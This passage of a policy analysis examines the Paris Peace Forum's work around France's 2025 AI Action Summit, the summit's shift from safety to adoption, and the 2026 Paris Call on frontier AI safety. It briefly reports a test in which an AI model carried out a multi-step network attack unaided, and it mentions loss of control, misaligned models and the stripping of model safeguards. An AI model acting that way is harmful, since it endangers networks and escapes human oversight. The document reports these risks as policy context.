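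The Forum followed up more clearly on the report's call for better information. In October 2025 it held a session on governing hostile uses of AI, with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the speakers, as UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025) records. The Forum and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also asked researchers what they still needed to find out about AI and cyber risk. In July 2026 the Forum launched INTAiC, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace, to collect evidence on how attackers actually use AI.

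The tone had changed by the time the Paris Peace Forum published *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), the network's first white paper, which says that attackers' use of AI has grown from a curiosity into "an industrial-scale capability". The paper cites industry data showing that operations by attackers using AI rose by about 89 per cent in 2025, and a test in which an AI model completed a 32-step attack on a company network without human help in three out of ten attempts. The test had no live defenders, so the result applies to poorly protected systems. The five steps don't depend on the level of threat, but an official who used them now would find it harder to conclude at step two that existing rules are enough.

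INTAiC serves a practical purpose, since AI developers can see what people ask their models to do and security firms can see the attacks that reach their customers, but neither has complete information. The Paris Peace Forum's *INTAiC* page lists Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense and several research and safety groups among the contributors, and the Forum promised the first major results for November 2026.

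Much of the evidence comes from companies with products to sell. At the UN event, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society argued that commercial developers gain from putting their own powerful models at the centre of the debate. He acknowledged that Hugging Face has an interest too, because it works on open models. Rice, the moderator, agreed that most of the evidence came from the private sector and asked how public bodies and researchers could produce more of their own.

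### The Africa meetings

The public accounts of the four events on Africa and development are much less detailed. The discussion at the Grand Palais lasted 45 minutes and continued a discussion from the Forum's November gathering. It covered infrastructure, governance, innovation and partnerships, and the hosts wanted "actionable progress". The Forum named no decision, project or sum of money that resulted from it.

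Even less is public about the meeting of ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries that promotes digital development. The ministers met for an hour and a half. In its description of the meeting, the Forum explains what the alliance is but gives no agenda.

The development event was the only one of the four open to anyone who registered. Start-ups presented their work, and a panel discussed AI in areas such as health, education and farming. The guide allotted only half an hour for both, and the event began at the same time as the ministers' meeting across the city. The Paris Peace Forum described the topics afterwards but did not report any agreement.

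Politicians, media executives and technology entrepreneurs met at the dinner to discuss false information on social media in Africa. The co-hosts included Jeune Afrique, a media group, and Concerto, a public-affairs firm. The hosts applied the Chatham House rule, under which guests may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule would have allowed the hosts to publish a summary without names, but the Forum's programme page lists the questions for the evening without any answers.

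Closed meetings can still have results. A minister may speak more frankly in private about a failed project, or meet someone who later funds a better one. Togo may be an example of such contacts, since its government joined the children's coalition and its digital ministry co-hosted the development event, but those ties may well predate the summit. Outsiders could credit the meetings with a later agreement or project only if its participants said the meetings led to it.

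### Is attendance an outcome?

The children's meeting launched a body and the Call to Action. The cyber roundtable launched a report, and a body followed 17 months later. Public evidence shows only conversations at the Africa meetings. Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Named organisations produced the Call to Action and the cyber report, presented them at the meetings and stayed involved afterwards. The Africa events had hosts and subjects, but no published document that anyone had to take further.

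Clara Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, argued at the UN event in July 2026 that governments could address some of the challenges "only by mixing expertise, point of views, and getting everyone in the same room". Rice added that most states had felt left out of a debate dominated by the leading AI powers. The case for convening is strongest for cybersecurity, where the evidence is scattered, and for small countries that have few other chances to question the companies.

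The objection is that attending requires little of participants. A company can improve its reputation by joining a coalition, sending someone to the launch and appearing on the list of members, all without changing its product. This is hard to rule out from the Forum's accounts of these meetings, as it was for the November 2024 sessions. The head of security and technology at the UN's disarmament research institute supports wide participation, but even he warned at the same event that ten days a year in a UN meeting room would not solve the problem. He wanted governments to use outside expertise in their own national and regional decisions.

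A good test of the children's coalition would be whether OpenAI or Anthropic delays or changes a product after a poor result in an independent evaluation.

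## How the Forum's work fitted France's emphasis on inclusive AI over safety

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments focused on the most advanced AI models and the severe harm they might cause. In Paris, France gave more attention to who would benefit from AI and how to get more people using it. Most of the Forum's work at the summit fitted this emphasis, though there is little sign that the Forum helped to choose it. France returned to the subject of severe risks in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Élysée organised.

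### From "safety" to "action"

The Bletchley summit focused on AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and on systems that might escape human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who counts himself part of the AI safety community, describes the summit's aims in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Governments wanted a scientific report on these risks, a place where companies could present their safety plans, and cooperation across borders. South Korea left "safety" out of the title of its May 2024 summit but continued this work.

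France changed the summit's focus as well as its name. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the American think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI and describes Macron's intended message as one of optimism and opportunity. Safety stayed on the agenda as part of "Trust in AI", one of the summit's five themes.

The final statement had a similar balance. Its title was *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and the Prime Minister of Canada published the full text. It has six priorities:

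- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without excessive market concentration;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- sustainability;
- international cooperation on governance.

The statement also has a short paragraph on safety near the end. In it, the signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and they promised nothing new on the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

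### Who signed, and who refused

The first list had 60 signatories: 58 states, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Others probably joined later, since Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* reports 63 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64.

The United Kingdom refused to sign the statement because it found the text too weak. Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British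 research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official reason, and its motives were apparently the opposite of Britain's. In his summit speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the Americans also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

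He also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and the UN but not to existential risk. If the report was right, the United States had only one of its three demands met, and it still refused to sign. France may never have intended to include existential risk, though.

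### The French case for the change

At the opening of the AI Action Summit, Bouverot said it was "high time" to leave science fiction behind and turn to AI's practical uses, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She was gentler in her article *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (2025), which acknowledges fears as well as hopes about AI and argues for reconciling innovation with national sovereignty and social and environmental responsibility. The summit's organisers had written in their press kit of AI that would "serve everyone" under "inclusive governance".

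Macron's case was partly economic. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and in his closing address he called for less red tape. But DW reported that he also argued that trustworthy AI needed regulation, which set him apart from Vance.

"France has a special message in AI," Vaïsse said in an interview at the summit, quoted in GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025). Asked about tensions with Washington, he added, "We certainly have a right to regulate." GZERO attributes the move from "safety" to "action" to the urgent need to balance innovation with regulation, but this is its own summary and may not be Vaïsse's view. In these two remarks, he defends France and Europe's right to make rules but does not argue for giving severe risks less attention.

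Bouverot's remark had a reasonable basis. Some researchers had complained that the talk of extinction at Bletchley drew attention away from harms that were already happening, such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Many governments also had no advanced AI companies of their own and had more immediate concerns, including whether their hospitals and schools would get useful AI at all.

### What the critics said

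Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at the summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to give their presentations on new security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. He also found little discussion of current harms at the summit, which weakens the claim that France had set aside distant dangers to focus on present ones.

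A second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The slogan was awkward because around 100 scientists had worked on the report that the organisers sidelined. The programme also included no follow-up to the companies' promise in Seoul to publish their safety plans by the Paris summit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement as it closed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political philosopher Rob Reich described a move away from risk and safety towards "AI opportunity and national self-interest". Unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism, Reich's also casts doubt on the summit's claim to be inclusive, since a government mainly concerned with winning investment may not care much about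 sharing the benefits.

The best defence of France's emphasis is that openness and inclusion make AI safer. The signatories wrote that an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" would enable AI to be safe, but they did not explain how. Openness can help because outside researchers can find faults in a model that its developer missed, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

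Wider participation works well against many ordinary harms. For example, a speech tool that misunderstands Togolese patients is dangerous in a clinic, and people in Togo are likely to notice first. Participation is less useful against the risks that worried Ó hÉigeartaigh. It would not stop a company from losing control of a model in its own data centre, and openness makes some misuse easier because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

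Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want later summits to combine the two agendas either. He expected that to cause confusion and weaken the results, and recommended separate talks on safety and security that focused more narrowly on the most advanced models.

### Where the Forum stood

The Forum's largest contribution, the call for projects, was about useful applications of AI and spreading them to more countries. Four of its seven events at the summit concerned Africa or developing countries. The children's coalition dealt with harm, but mainly to users of everyday products.

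Severe risks had a smaller place in the Forum's work, but it did not dismiss them. The call had a safety subtheme, which attracted 58 of the 770 applications, or about 7.5 per cent. One of the fifty exhibits was MIT's database of AI risks. The Forum also held its roundtable on AI and cyber risk during the summit and, three months earlier, a discussion of AI companies' voluntary commitments.

The cyber roundtable took place outside the Grand Palais, as did the safety events Ó hÉigeartaigh describes. Most of the Forum's other meetings, including those on Africa and development, also took place outside it, so the roundtable's location is not evidence that the organisers wanted to keep the subject out of sight.

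All of this shows that the Forum carried out France's agenda and added some safety work of its own. There is no public evidence that it shaped the agenda, such as a Forum proposal or draft that the organisers later adopted, or testimony from someone involved in the decisions. The timing also makes this less likely. By 30 August 2024, when the Forum launched its call, France had already settled on the name "AI Action Summit", and the thematic groups had been meeting since the summer.

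States also controlled the final statement. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had a version ready for adoption on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. A group led by one Indian and one French official had worked on governance earlier. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists its members as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. The Forum could have been one of the ten, but Singh and Verdier do not name them.

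Influence through personal contact is harder to rule out. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Bouverot was a moderator at its November 2024 gathering. She had plenty of chances to hear the Forum's views, but she could just as easily have used the gathering to promote an existing agenda.

### More attention to misuse in 2025

The clearest change at the Forum's next gathering, in October 2025, was the session on hostile uses of AI with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about severe risks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recorded the session under a title that mentions the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Governments had avoided that term in their February statement.

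This was one of 81 sessions in the programme, so calling it a new direction for the whole Forum would overstate its importance. It continued the Forum's earlier work on cyber risk, which later led to the INTAiC network. The Forum was paying public attention to severe risks, at least those from misuse, a year before the Élysée published the Paris Call.

### The Paris Call of 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers, many of them by video. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The participants produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published in full as a "declaration".

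The Élysée organised the session. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited specialists to the palace as part of a series called Global Tech Thinkers. The photograph with Stanciuc's article shows the meeting there, and the Élysée issued the result as its own press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

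The connection with the Forum is mostly timing. The Élysée dates the ninth gathering to 9 and 10 November and mentions the video session in its account. But the Paris Peace Forum's *2026 Forum* (2026), the programme published beforehand, covers only 10 and 11 November, so by the Forum's own calendar the Call came out the evening before the gathering began. The Forum may have helped with invitations, but there is no public evidence that it did.

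The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three groups of commitments about frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Some are direct promises, but in others the signatories only "recognise" a need or agree to explore an idea.

| Subject | Direct promises | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | All: establish a common framework, cooperate more on technical work, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository | Shared standards and tools "would" support the framework; existing networks "can" help make results comparable |
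| Responsibility | All: comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers: disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks; support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate"; be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use; work on clear governance with independent oversight | Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, and the need for constant risk management, monitoring of new capabilities, internal attack tests and protection for staff who report problems. Incentives "can" encourage safety |
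| Warnings and incidents | All: share information, report incidents and set up early warning. Governments: offer whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | All see value in classifying incidents the same way and quickly sharing news of serious ones and of warning signs; they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks, including loss of control, from autonomous models or misaligned ones, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Governments had left these subjects out of the 2025 statement.

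The list of signatories changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list, and neither government explains why. Four civil-society and research organisations also signed the Call: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

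The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and Dutch versions add verification, which matters because a promise to test models means little if nobody can check the tests.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. India, France's co-chair in 2025, is on neither list. The Call covers severe risks in far more detail than the 2025 statement, but far fewer governments support it, and only one of them is African.

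CeSIA, the French safety centre that has worked with the Forum on cyber risk, said the Call was too weak. That seems fair, because the Call has no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on acceptable risk, and words such as "appropriate" leave companies a lot of discretion. Its promise on shutdowns may be the most useful, because it covers models that a company is still training or using internally, before the public knows they exist.

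### Did France change its mind?

France seems to have reversed its position on severe risks. Its envoy opened the February 2025 summit by telling delegates to leave science fiction behind, but in November 2026 its president published a text that names loss of control as a danger. The Call also builds on the companies' safety commitments from Seoul, which the 2025 programme had neglected. Britain's signature is further evidence, since it had refused to sign the 2025 statement partly because it did too little on security.

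France has not given up its earlier aims, however. The Call begins by stating that AI should be "widely available to all", and its stated purpose is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". In the passage on people removing safeguards, developers acknowledge that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models. On 2 December the presidency announced a public-private research venture (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). A day later Macron urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026). The Forum's programme for 10 November included a roundtable on making the most of AI openness.

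Macron explained his decision to act by writing after the meeting that "artificial intelligence is advancing very quickly" and posed "real risks to our collective security", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The Forum's cyber researchers had also become more concerned, moving from a fairly calm report in February 2025 to a warning in 2026 about attacks on an industrial scale. Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted in 2025 that a major incident with a powerful model might revive governments' concern, but Macron did not identify one in his post.

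Diplomacy probably also played a part. The Call refers to a G7 meeting on AI in Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's reflections on the Council's discussions. So France was already treating AI as an international security issue before Macron called the November session, and other governments were starting to do the same.

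The Call is best understood as an addition to France's agenda, one that more capable AI probably made urgent. France still wants wide access, open models and more investment, but it no longer treats the most severe risks as a distraction from those goals.
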